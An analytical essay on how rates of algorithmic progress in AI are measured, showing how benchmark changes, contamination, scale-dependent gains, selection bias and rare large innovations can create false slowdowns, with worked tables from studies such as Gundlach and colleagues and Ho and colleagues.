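A benchmark saturates when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. If the analyst measures progress by scores, the curve flattens because few points are left to gain. Gundlach and colleagues partly correct for this by using the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. The correction can't help once the remaining errors are mostly mistakes in the answer key.

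The direct method has a less obvious version of this problem. Once a level is easy to reach, few developers try to reach it with less compute, so the last record stands and the trend line goes flat. One exception is a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Contestants keep setting new records, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that their gains since 2019 are equivalent to about 1.6× less compute a year. The contest also fixes the training data, and a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the figure to about 2.2×. This measure is unusually stable, but contestants can still tune their methods to the contest in ways that would not work elsewhere.

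Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which lets later models score higher without being more capable. The compute needed to reach a given score then appears to fall faster than it does. When developers filter out the questions, or evaluators switch to a new test, the measured rate of progress drops, which looks like a slowdown. Training data that resembles the test can have a similar effect. Andrej Karpathy used a newer dataset to match the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, with 3 to 4 times fewer tokens. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that the newer data may be closer to HellaSwag rather than better in general.

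Other measures miss real gains. Ho and colleagues count only pre-training, which leaves out improvements in fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), in prompting a model to reason step by step, and in letting it search through possible answers. If laboratories moved their best researchers from pre-training to this later work, a measure of loss would show a slowdown even if the capability achieved with a given amount of compute were still rising as fast as before.

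Switching from a measure that misses these gains to one that includes them has the opposite effect. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3× to 60× a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a level of capability. The low end is an average for pre-training up to 2023, and the high end is for benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025. Plotted in date order, the two figures would look like a jump from 1.6 to 5.9 doublings a year. Some of the jump may be real, but the change of measure could account for much of it.

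An index can change without changing its name. Scher notes that the Artificial Analysis index probably favors recent models because it includes tasks such as using software tools, which few developers trained models to do two years earlier. Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for its Capabilities Index in November 2026. Comparing scores from before and after such a change requires recalculating all of them with one version.

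### A worked example

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, or 1.5 efficiency doublings a year, for four years. Evaluators use benchmark A for the first two years and then switch to benchmark B. B's pass mark looks equivalent to A's but is slightly harder, and reaching it always takes four times as much compute.

| Year | Compute to pass A | Compute to pass B | What the analyst records |
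|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 (A) |
| 1 | 35.4 | 141 | 35.4 (A) |
| 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 (A) |
| 3 | 4.4 | 17.7 | 17.7 (B) |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.25 | 6.25 (B) |

A line fitted to years 0 to 2 gives the correct rate of 1.5 doublings a year, and a line fitted to years 2 to 4 gives 0.5. The analyst would report that progress had slowed by two thirds, although only the test had changed. If B were four times easier than A, the second line would give 2.5 doublings a year and the analyst would report a speed-up.

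The problem is easy to see in this table because the requirement rises in year 3. It would be much harder to spot in real data, with errors of a factor of two or more in each compute estimate.

The analyst can correct for the change of benchmark by testing the year-2 model on both. The model that barely passes A with 12.5 units would need 50 to pass B, so dividing the later figures by four recovers the true trend. Ho and colleagues make a similar correction by giving each benchmark its own constant.

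Giving each benchmark its own constant doesn't help if their rates of progress differ. In the preprint's direct estimates, the rate was 2.0 doublings a year at GPT-2's performance level and 0.8 at Megatron-LM's. An analyst who used the first level for early models and the second for later ones would find a 60% slowdown, and adjusting for difficulty would not remove it.

### Keeping the measure fixed

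An analyst who wants to test for a slowdown can avoid most of these false changes by following a few rules:

1. Choose the benchmark, its version, the scoring method and the performance levels before looking at the trend. Use the same ones on both sides of the suspected breakpoint.
2. Use several levels and report a rate for each. Leave out levels that only one or two models have reached, and levels so easy that developers no longer try to reach them cheaply.
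3. Compare levels at the same age as well as following each one over time. For example, compare the fall in the first two years after a model reached a 2021 level with the fall in the first two years after a model reached a 2024 level.
4. If the benchmark has to change, test the same models on the old and new versions, ideally for a year or more. Estimate the difference in difficulty and the difference in rate from this overlap.
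5. Test old models again with the current procedure instead of copying their published scores, and check the results against questions written after the models' training.
6. Count compute and gains from the same stages of training throughout. If the scores include post-training, the compute should too. Set a limit on how much computing a model may use to answer each question.
7. With prices, use the same kind of seller throughout, and adjust for the change in hardware costs in each year rather than the average over all of them.
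8. Remove each model in turn and refit. If a slowdown disappears when one model does, report that along with the result.

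## Separating algorithmic progress from growth in compute

Results on a fixed benchmark are not enough to determine the rate of algorithmic progress, because developers were enlarging their training runs while they improved their algorithms. The regressions described earlier separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute by assuming that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. If that factor grows with compute, some of the measured progress comes from growth in compute, and the measured rate will drop when that growth slows.

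### Parallel shifts and slope changes

For a given training method, loss falls roughly as a power of training compute:

L − E = k/C^α

E is again the loss that no model can get below, C is training compute, and k and α are constants that describe the method. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and α sets how steep it is.

If a new method has a lower k and the same α, its line runs parallel to the old one. The compute-equivalent gain is then the same at every scale, so an experiment of any size would reveal it.

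A new method may instead have a larger α, in which case the lines spread apart as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain is proportional to

C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C is the compute that the developer spends on the new method. Suppose α is 0.06 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one. The exponent is then 0.5, so the gain doubles every time compute quadruples. If compute quadruples every year and the gain starts at 5×, it will be 10× after one year, 20× after two and 40× after three. An analyst who compares each year's model with the old method will report one doubling a year of algorithmic progress, although nobody has had a new idea since the start. If compute then grows only 2× a year, the analyst will report half a doubling a year, which looks like a severe slowdown in algorithms.

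The gain from an algorithmic innovation can also shrink with scale. Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a finding that filtering the training data helps at small amounts of compute but does harm at large ones. Growth in compute would reduce the measured gain from an innovation like that.

### The scaling experiments

To find out whether real innovations change the slope, Gundlach and colleagues trained a modern transformer, an LSTM built to good pre-transformer practice, and a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to early versions, each at many sizes. All the models used the same web text and tokenizer. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and gave each model 40 training tokens per parameter, about twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop too early to use its compute well.

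For each design, they then took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes to the points at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

| Design | Parameters | Fitted exponent α | Effect of 10× more compute on the modern transformer's gain over this design |
|---|---|---|---|
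| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.093 | – |
| Retro transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 0.089 | Grows about 1.1× |
| LSTM | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 0.067 | Grows about 2.4× |

The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the gain from the four newer components is about the same at any scale. The LSTM's line is flatter. It needs 7.9× as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29× as much to reach 4.4, which is about as good as guessing among 80 equally likely tokens. Extending the lines to the compute developers used in 2017 gives about 77×. Earlier estimates for the switch from LSTMs to transformers are in the same region. Gundlach and colleagues list 60× from Ho and colleagues and 20× to 50× from another group, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

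The lines fit closely, with 95% intervals on the exponents of at most ±0.001, but a close fit does little to rule out the main risk, which is that the LSTMs were not performing as well as they could. Researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tested some obvious changes to the LSTM. Adding a second layer made it worse at every scale, and removing dropout (a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training) lowered the loss of one model from 6.5 to 5.9. They still acknowledge that a thorough search at every scale could improve the LSTM's slope. Several earlier studies had found that the choice of design hardly affects the exponent, although one in speech modeling found steeper scaling for transformers.

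The gains also depend somewhat on the fitted lines. The 7.9× gain becomes 5.9× when measured from individual training runs. According to the published fit, an LSTM would need close to 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the harder loss level. That is probably more than the largest LSTM run used, so the 29× gain may involve some extrapolation.

### From small experiments to 2023

To calculate their headline total, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year, read the gain off their lines at each year's compute, and added estimates for innovations they had not tested at scale. At the 2023 level of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360×. This averages about 2.1× a year, or 1.1 doublings a year, from 2012 to 2023.

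Ho and colleagues' average rate implied a 22,000× gain over the same period, or 14.4 doublings. The reconstruction gives 11.7 doublings, about four fifths as many.

The experiments stop far short of 2023 compute. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer would have used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The fitted range therefore covers little more than one power of ten, and the extrapolation extends it by almost five, so small errors in a slope have a large effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value. The total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. Since 22,000× lies within that range, the experiments don't show that Ho and colleagues were wrong about the total, though they do suggest that it came from different sources.

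The paper's first version, from 2025, gave a total of about 20,000× (21,400×), which readers still quote. That figure was an extrapolation to 2025 compute, so its closeness to Ho and colleagues' 22,000× is misleading. The first version's total for 2023 was 6,930×, which the revision halved by fitting better lines to the same few designs.

Part of the 3,360× comes from a change that has nothing to do with network design. The scaling law that Kaplan and others published in 2020 led to large models trained on relatively little data, and the Chinchilla work of 2022 showed that developers should increase model size and data together. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching rules. It gives about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² and 7× at 10²³. This is a single discovery, yet its measured value keeps rising as runs get bigger. (The formula assumes that developers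 really had followed the older rule, which is unclear for many models.)

### The same models against two reference algorithms

Gains that grow with compute explain the projected sequence of models mentioned earlier, whose advantage rises 63% a year over an LSTM but stays at 2× over a standard transformer. The sequence is one unchanged design, which a developer trains every year on exponentially more compute. Gundlach and colleagues chose a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, meaning that only some of the network's parameters work on each token. The standard, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters on every token. If the gain over the LSTM starts at 100× (a figure chosen for illustration), the record looks like this:

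| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100× | 2× |
| 1 | 163× | 2× |
| 2 | 266× | 2× |
| 3 | 433× | 2× |
| Rate of progress | 0.7 doublings a year | 0 |

Both columns are correct. The LSTM column shows how much compute a developer still using LSTMs would need to keep pace. No such developer exists, and growth in that column does not help developers who already use transformers. Gundlach and colleagues point out that even guaranteed exponential progress against a fixed old algorithm would not guarantee any progress over current models.

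An analyst can easily create a false slowdown by joining estimates that use different reference designs. Studies of the 2010s used LSTMs or other early designs as the reference, while a study today would more likely use a transformer, so the rate will fall where the two series join. Regressions also have a reference, although it is less visible because it consists of whatever designs were common in the reference year.

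Using a recent reference algorithm reduces the problem but may not remove it. Forethought cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts models, which estimated gains of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute. If so, a constant 2× is too simple, and the right-hand column would also rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues accept in their revised paper that newer ways of scaling these models may be scale-dependent.

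A more direct correction is to estimate progress at a fixed amount of compute. Using the first version's figures, Forethought reports a gain of 155× by 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400× at the compute that developers actually used. Measured from 2017, the doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, so the rate of progress roughly halves. Most of the remaining gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers. Fixing compute at a level other than 10¹⁸ FLOP would also give a different doubling time.

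All of this concerns pre-training loss. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily after pre-training. Forethought thinks this training probably works better at larger scale too, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

### Selection bias in the regressions

Regressions on published models have another weakness, which would remain even if every innovation were a parallel shift. Ho and colleagues' equation treats all models from the same year as equally efficient. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ in efficiency and decide how much to spend after seeing how good their algorithms are.

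To show the consequences, Whitfill keeps only the data term of the scaling law. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

where D is the amount of training data, Y is the year, and ε is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind that year's trend. The rate of progress is β_year/β. The regression includes every term except ε, which nobody outside the laboratory observes. If ε were unrelated to D, leaving it out would only add noise.

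Suppose the laboratories with the best algorithms in a given year also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes all the advantage to data. The estimate of β is then too high, the estimate of β_year is too low, and progress looks slower than it is. If these laboratories instead use less data than their rivals, the bias is reversed. The regression underestimates the effect of data and attributes the rest of the improvement to the date, so progress looks faster than it is.

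Whitfill finds it plausible that companies with better algorithms use more training compute, and also plausible that they use less. A company that is good at building data pipelines is probably good at algorithms too. But a company whose algorithms already put it in the lead has less reason to pay for a huge training run.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. Whitfill set the true rate at 45% a year (0.65 doublings) and generated 1,000 datasets for each correlation between ε and the logarithm of the data.

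| Correlation between algorithm quality and amount of data | Estimated rate per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 1.34 |
| 0 | 45% (the true rate) | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 16.5% | 0.24 |

The sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

The evidence for the direction of the bias is the gap between two estimates of β. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, and so cannot be affected by this kind of selection, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Because the rate of algorithmic progress is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that it is overstated by a factor of around nine. He adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

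The factor of nine is hard to accept literally. It would reduce the preprint's rate to about 0.14 doublings a year, or only 3× between 2012 and 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9× at the easier of their two loss levels. In Whitfill's formulas, selection that lowers the estimate of β also raises the estimate of β_year. If selection alone had cut β from 0.37 to 0.04, it would have raised β_year by about 0.33 times the yearly growth in the logarithm of the data. The preprint's estimate of β_year was only 0.036. Training sets certainly grew by more than about 12% a year, so the true β_year would have to be negative, meaning that algorithms got worse. Selection may well inflate the published rate, but it can't explain most of the difference in β.

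For detecting a slowdown, the size of the bias matters less than whether it changed. A constant bias cannot create a slowdown, because it shifts the earlier and later estimates by the same amount. (It can make a real one look smaller. If the true rate falls from 1.0 to 0.5 doublings a year and the bias adds 1.0 to both, the measured fall is only from 2.0 to 1.5.)

A changing bias can make measured progress slow down even when true progress doesn't. In the simulation, a shift in the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 would cut the measured rate from 93% to 16.5% a year while true progress continued at 45%. Such a shift could plausibly happen if early papers came largely from groups with good ideas and small budgets, and later ones from companies with both the best algorithms and the most compute.

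The bias can change even when the selection doesn't. In Whitfill's formula, the bias is proportional to the true rate of progress plus the growth rate of the training data. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 log units a year, the data grows at 1.0, and selection adds 40% of their sum. The measured rate is then 1.1. If the growth rate of the data falls to 0.5, the measured rate falls to 0.9. Algorithmic progress would appear to have slowed by almost a fifth, even though its true rate was unchanged.

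### Why a falling share is not a falling rate

Ho and colleagues found that algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute fell, but this can happen without any change in the rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that algorithms and compute each contribute 1.5 doublings of effective compute a year, so algorithms' share is 50%. If developers then raise the growth of compute to 3 doublings a year, the share falls to a third even though algorithms are improving as fast as before. The share would also fall to a third if algorithms sped up to 2 doublings a year while compute sped up to 4.

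The reverse mistake is also possible. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would account for all of the remaining improvement, however slow it was.

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute isn't well defined. Suppose a developer adopts a new design and also raises compute 100-fold. The new design's gain is 5× at the old scale and 50× at the new one, so effective compute rises 5,000×. Counting the design change first gives 5× for algorithms and 1,000× for compute. Counting compute first gives 100× for compute and 50× for algorithms. Algorithms' share, in logarithms, is therefore 19% or 46%, and nothing in the data favors either order. Averaging over the two orders gives a single figure, but it still changes with the amount of compute.

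### When effective compute is not a product

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues examine the multiplication behind effective compute. The usual model is

C = A × T

where C is now an index of capability (in other parts of this section it is compute), T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Nobody observes A, so researchers calculate it as C/T, the capability that compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the part of economic growth left over after counting labor and capital.

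The calculation only works if the equation is right. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support. The table applies this formula to invented figures. Compute grows 4× a year for two years and then stays constant, and algorithms improve only after that.

| Year | True algorithmic efficiency (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Calculated efficiency (C/T) |
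|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 160 | 25,600 | 160 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 160 | 25,600 | 160 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 160 | 25,600 | 160 |

For the first two years, the analyst calculates algorithmic progress of 4× a year when there was none. For the next two, the analyst calculates no progress, although algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. The calculated rate equals the growth rate of compute in all four years. The truth is presumably somewhere between this case and the usual model, but any mixture of the two makes the calculated rate depend partly on the growth of compute.

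Cunningham and colleagues regard the results of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence that C = A × T is wrong. The results are not conclusive about the size of the effect, because that estimate depends on a long extrapolation. But the difference in slopes within the tested range is good evidence that the effect exists, at least for the step from LSTMs to transformers.

The implications of the difference are less clear, because causation could also run from compute to algorithms. Scaling up may have led developers to find algorithms that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a world in which researchers already know the designs for superintelligence but cannot afford enough compute to use them. They suggest that we don't live in that world, because researchers short of compute would have no incentive to look for such designs and no means of testing them. If compute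 stayed scarce for a long time, researchers might turn to getting more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

On this explanation, progress at small scale was slow because researchers directed their effort elsewhere, so the historical rate is weak evidence of how fast small-scale progress could be. Both explanations predict the same record for the years when compute was growing, so data from those years cannot distinguish them. Observations from a period of slow compute growth would help, as would experiments that hold compute fixed.

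### What a slowdown in compute would do to measured progress

Gains from past innovations such as the transformer would automatically stop growing, or grow more slowly, as soon as compute did. Suppose that new ideas, all of them parallel shifts, add a steady 0.5 doublings a year (an illustrative figure) to the 63% a year (0.7 doublings) from the reference example.

| Growth in training compute | Growing gain from old ideas | Gain from new ideas | Measured rate against an LSTM | Measured rate against a recent transformer |
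|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× a year | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2× a year | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Measured against an LSTM, the rate of algorithmic progress falls by about 30% when compute doubles half as often, and by almost 60% when compute stops growing. Researchers have good ideas as often as before in every row.

The fall reflects a real slowdown in the growth of effective compute, and forecasts need to account for it. In the first row, effective compute grows by about 3.2 doublings a year, 2.0 from compute and 1.2 from algorithms. A forecaster who expects compute to level off, but treats the algorithmic rate as independent of compute growth, will still predict 1.2 doublings a year, when the example gives 0.5.

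By contrast, the rate measured at a fixed loss would not change at first, because the compute needed to reach a given loss, such as 5.3, doesn't depend on how much anyone spends at the frontier. But the frontier would stop reaching new, harder levels, so an average over all levels would come to rely on older, easier ones. That average would drift downward because gains are smaller at easier levels.

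The later effects are harder to predict. Forethought argues that growing compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to find, because the advantage of a good design becomes too large to miss. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also reduce the supply of new ideas, and the 0.5 in the table would fall. The redirected research that Cunningham and colleagues describe would raise that figure again, perhaps only after several years. In the meantime, an analyst using an old reference algorithm or a regression on published models would probably see a fall in the measured rate, and could not tell from this alone whether researchers were running out of ideas.

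## When a few large innovations supply most of the gain

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies often find improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10×. It takes almost 13 improvements of 1.2×, compounded, to match one of 10×. If most of the gain comes from the rare large innovations, the measured rate of progress for any period depends heavily on how many of them occurred in it.

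### Small gains from single components

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component back to an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Change from older to newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
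|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding (how the network knows the order of tokens) | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Place of normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | Under 1.05× |
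| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these gains reaches 2×, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. The retro transformer differs from the modern one in every row except the optimizer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 3.55× advantage for the modern design, but the measured advantage was 1.33×. Including the step from the LSTM to the retro transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

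Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Neural network components probably also work best with others of their own generation.

Some of the shortfall may come from the method. The 1.33× is the distance between two fitted scaling lines, while the single-component gains come from individual training runs. In individual runs, the modern transformer's advantage is 2.7×, much closer to 3.55×. In the LSTM comparison, however, individual runs give 5.9×, even further below 21.7×.

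Adding up the gains that papers claim for their own innovations therefore tends to overstate recent progress. In this case the claimed gains sum to 4.4 doublings, but the measured total is 3.0.

### Two estimates of the transformer's share

At 2023 compute levels, most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct comes from one design change. This table splits their 3,360× total, which they extrapolated from small scaling experiments.

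| Source of the gain | Gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other innovations, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |

They conclude that progress is "punctuated", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

Ho and colleagues estimated a much smaller gain from the transformer, using their collection of published models. They added a term to their equation that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The best fit was a 5.4% cut, equivalent to 9.6× more compute at the scale of recent frontier models (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×). On a log scale, that is about 23% of their total gain of roughly 22,000×, or nearly two years of average progress.

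The difference in totals explains little of the disagreement. A 9.6× gain would still be 28% of the smaller total, and a 352× gain would still be 59% of the larger one. The disagreement comes mainly from the size of the step itself, which differs for two reasons.

With a constant 5.4% cut, the transformer's advantage barely grows with scale. In Ho and colleagues' equation, it rises from 8.4× at 10²² FLOP to 9.6× at 10²⁵ FLOP. On the scaling lines that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the advantage over an LSTM would grow about 14-fold over the same range. Later transformers were also larger, so the regression probably attributes some of this growth to the date.

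The two studies also compare the transformer with different models. Gundlach and colleagues use a generic LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, while Ho and colleagues use 127 other models, including later LSTMs and newer rivals such as state-space models, which had also improved.

The two estimates still differ after allowing for the uncertainty in each. The interval from Ho and colleagues corresponds to a share of about 15% to 36%. The sensitivity range that Gundlach and colleagues give for their total (485× to 35,860×) corresponds to a share of about 63% to 78% if only the transformer step varies. The 23% estimate is probably too low, because the scaling experiments contradict the assumption of a constant cut, and the 72% estimate is probably too high, because the reconstruction leaves out better data.

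(The 60× estimate that Gundlach and colleagues credit to Ho and colleagues seems to be Hernandez and Brown's machine-translation result, which Ho and colleagues only quote as background.)

### A staircase instead of a smooth trend

Suppose small improvements add a steady 0.5 doublings a year, and a 10× innovation (3.3 doublings) arrives on average once every five years. The long-run rate is about 1.2 doublings a year, but estimates from short periods will rarely match it because the large gains arrive all at once. If the only large innovation in a nine-year record arrives in year 5, the measured rate is 0.5 doublings a year for years 0 to 3, 1.6 for years 3 to 6, and 0.5 again for years 6 to 9. The drop from 1.6 to 0.5 looks like a 69% slowdown, although the data are exact and the underlying process has not changed.

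If large innovations arrive at random, the number in a period varies by chance, and the standard deviation of the average rate is

s × √(λ/W)

where s is the size of a step in doublings, λ is the average number of steps a year and W is the length of the period in years. In the example, a five-year average has a standard deviation of 0.66 doublings a year. The difference between two consecutive five-year averages has a standard deviation of 0.94, which is about four fifths of the long-run rate.

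Collecting more models from the same period between steps gives hardly any information about how often steps occur, though a hundred of them can give a precise estimate of progress within that period. Every model published after the transformer benefits from the same step, so the errors around a straight trend line are correlated. Models tend to fall below the line just before a step and above it just after. The bootstrap doesn't capture this uncertainty, because each resampled dataset is drawn from the same history of steps. Ho and colleagues allowed for correlation within papers, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the errors are correlated across all the models of an era.

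Real steps are less sharp than this because developers adopt a new design over several years, and the gain from a scale-dependent innovation keeps growing as training runs get bigger. This makes a staircase harder to recognize and a slow stretch easier to mistake for a change in the trend.

### How long a gap has to be

A forecaster might see a long wait since the last large innovation as a sign of a slowdown. If large innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate of one every five years, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−T/5). The last column shows the same chance if the rate has halved.

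| Years without a large innovation | Chance if they arrive once in five years | Chance if they arrive once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 37% | 61% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 22% |

If large innovations arrive at random, once every five years on average, a gap of at least five years has a 37% chance of occurring without any slowdown. The gap has to reach about 15 years before that chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A five-year gap is only about 1.6 times as likely if the rate has halved as if it hasn't, so it should only slightly strengthen a forecaster's belief that progress has slowed.

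These figures assume that the old rate is known, but it is uncertain. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues contains two large steps in eleven years, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which gives a 95% interval for the average wait of about 18 months to 45 years. If the average wait were 18 months, a five-year gap would have a chance of about 4% and would be real evidence of a slowdown. If it were 45 years, the chance would be 90% and the gap would be almost no evidence of one.

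The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because laboratories have greatly expanded their research. If more research brings large innovations sooner, a long gap is more surprising than the table suggests.

### Late recognition

Progress tends to look poor in the most recent years because people often learn how important an innovation was only after the field has scaled it up. The Chinchilla rule, which corrected the older Kaplan rule, is an example. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, says the correction came only in 2022 probably because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required an expensive series of large runs.

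Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas may even hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. Researchers who test only small models would discard these ideas. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training, and training on human ratings of a model's answers, would plausibly have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2. They became important at about the scale of GPT-4.

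Late recognition of large innovations can make ordinary progress look like a slowdown. Suppose it always takes two years to recognize a large innovation. In the most recent five years, only innovations from the first three could then be known. If large innovations arrive at random, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none from those five years is 55%, compared with 37% if recognition were immediate.

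Analysts can also overestimate recent progress if they accept the gains that new papers report from small experiments before anyone has tried the ideas in a large run. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

Late recognition mainly affects estimates that add up known innovations. A regression on published models, or a direct comparison of how much compute they needed, reflects an innovation's gain as soon as developers use it, even if nobody has identified the cause. These methods still lag while developers adopt the idea and its gain grows with scale.

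### Whether reasoning models are such a step

Reasoning models go through a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, and they write out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimate how large an algorithmic improvement reasoning models brought in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

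One analysis fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. It used the curve to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match o1's score, and divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. The result was about 9× on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Estimates across three math and science benchmarks, and from a similar comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

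Ho and Berg describe these estimates as highly uncertain. They had to guess which models were pairs, and their curve leaves out other algorithmic progress, which could make the gain look too small. The benchmarks could make it look too large, because reasoning helps most on tasks with easily checked answers. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, including one for creative writing and one for identifying where a photograph was taken.

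A gain of 10× is 3.3 doublings, or more than two years of progress at 1.5 doublings a year. This would make reasoning the first large step since the Chinchilla rule, about as large on these benchmarks as Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. But part of the gain isn't a saving in training compute. Based on the Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half to reasoning training and half to longer thinking when the model answers, which increased the number of tokens written 10 to 20 times. The philosopher Toby Ord gives more weight to these extra tokens, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model, though he notes that reasoning models beat their base models on math and science even with thinking switched off.

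If training and longer thinking contribute equally, on a log scale, to a 10× gain from reasoning models, each accounts for about 3×. An analyst who limits the compute a model may use to answer would then measure a gain of about 3×, roughly the size of the Chinchilla step. An analyst who allows any amount of thinking would measure 10×, and one who measures loss on ordinary text would see hardly any gain.

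The estimated rate also depends on the period a study covers. A study of math benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 includes the arrival of reasoning models, so it will find a higher rate than a study that starts in 2025, unless later improvements to reasoning are just as large. Ho and Berg expected high returns from further reasoning training for at least another year, so the gain from reasoning models may also be spread over several years.

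### The case for many small improvements, especially in data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that what people call algorithmic progress is largely better training data. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Beren attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's larger training set and, above all, its closer match to benchmark tasks. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, and Qwen3 from large amounts of synthetic math, code and quiz questions. Laboratories also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Beren writes from experience in the field and admits that he offers no detailed evidence, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

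Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public training dataset, starting with GPT-2's recipe and web pages linked from Reddit. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss on one text, which would favor models trained on similar text.

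| Source of the gain, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Better model recipes | 3.7× | 1.24× |
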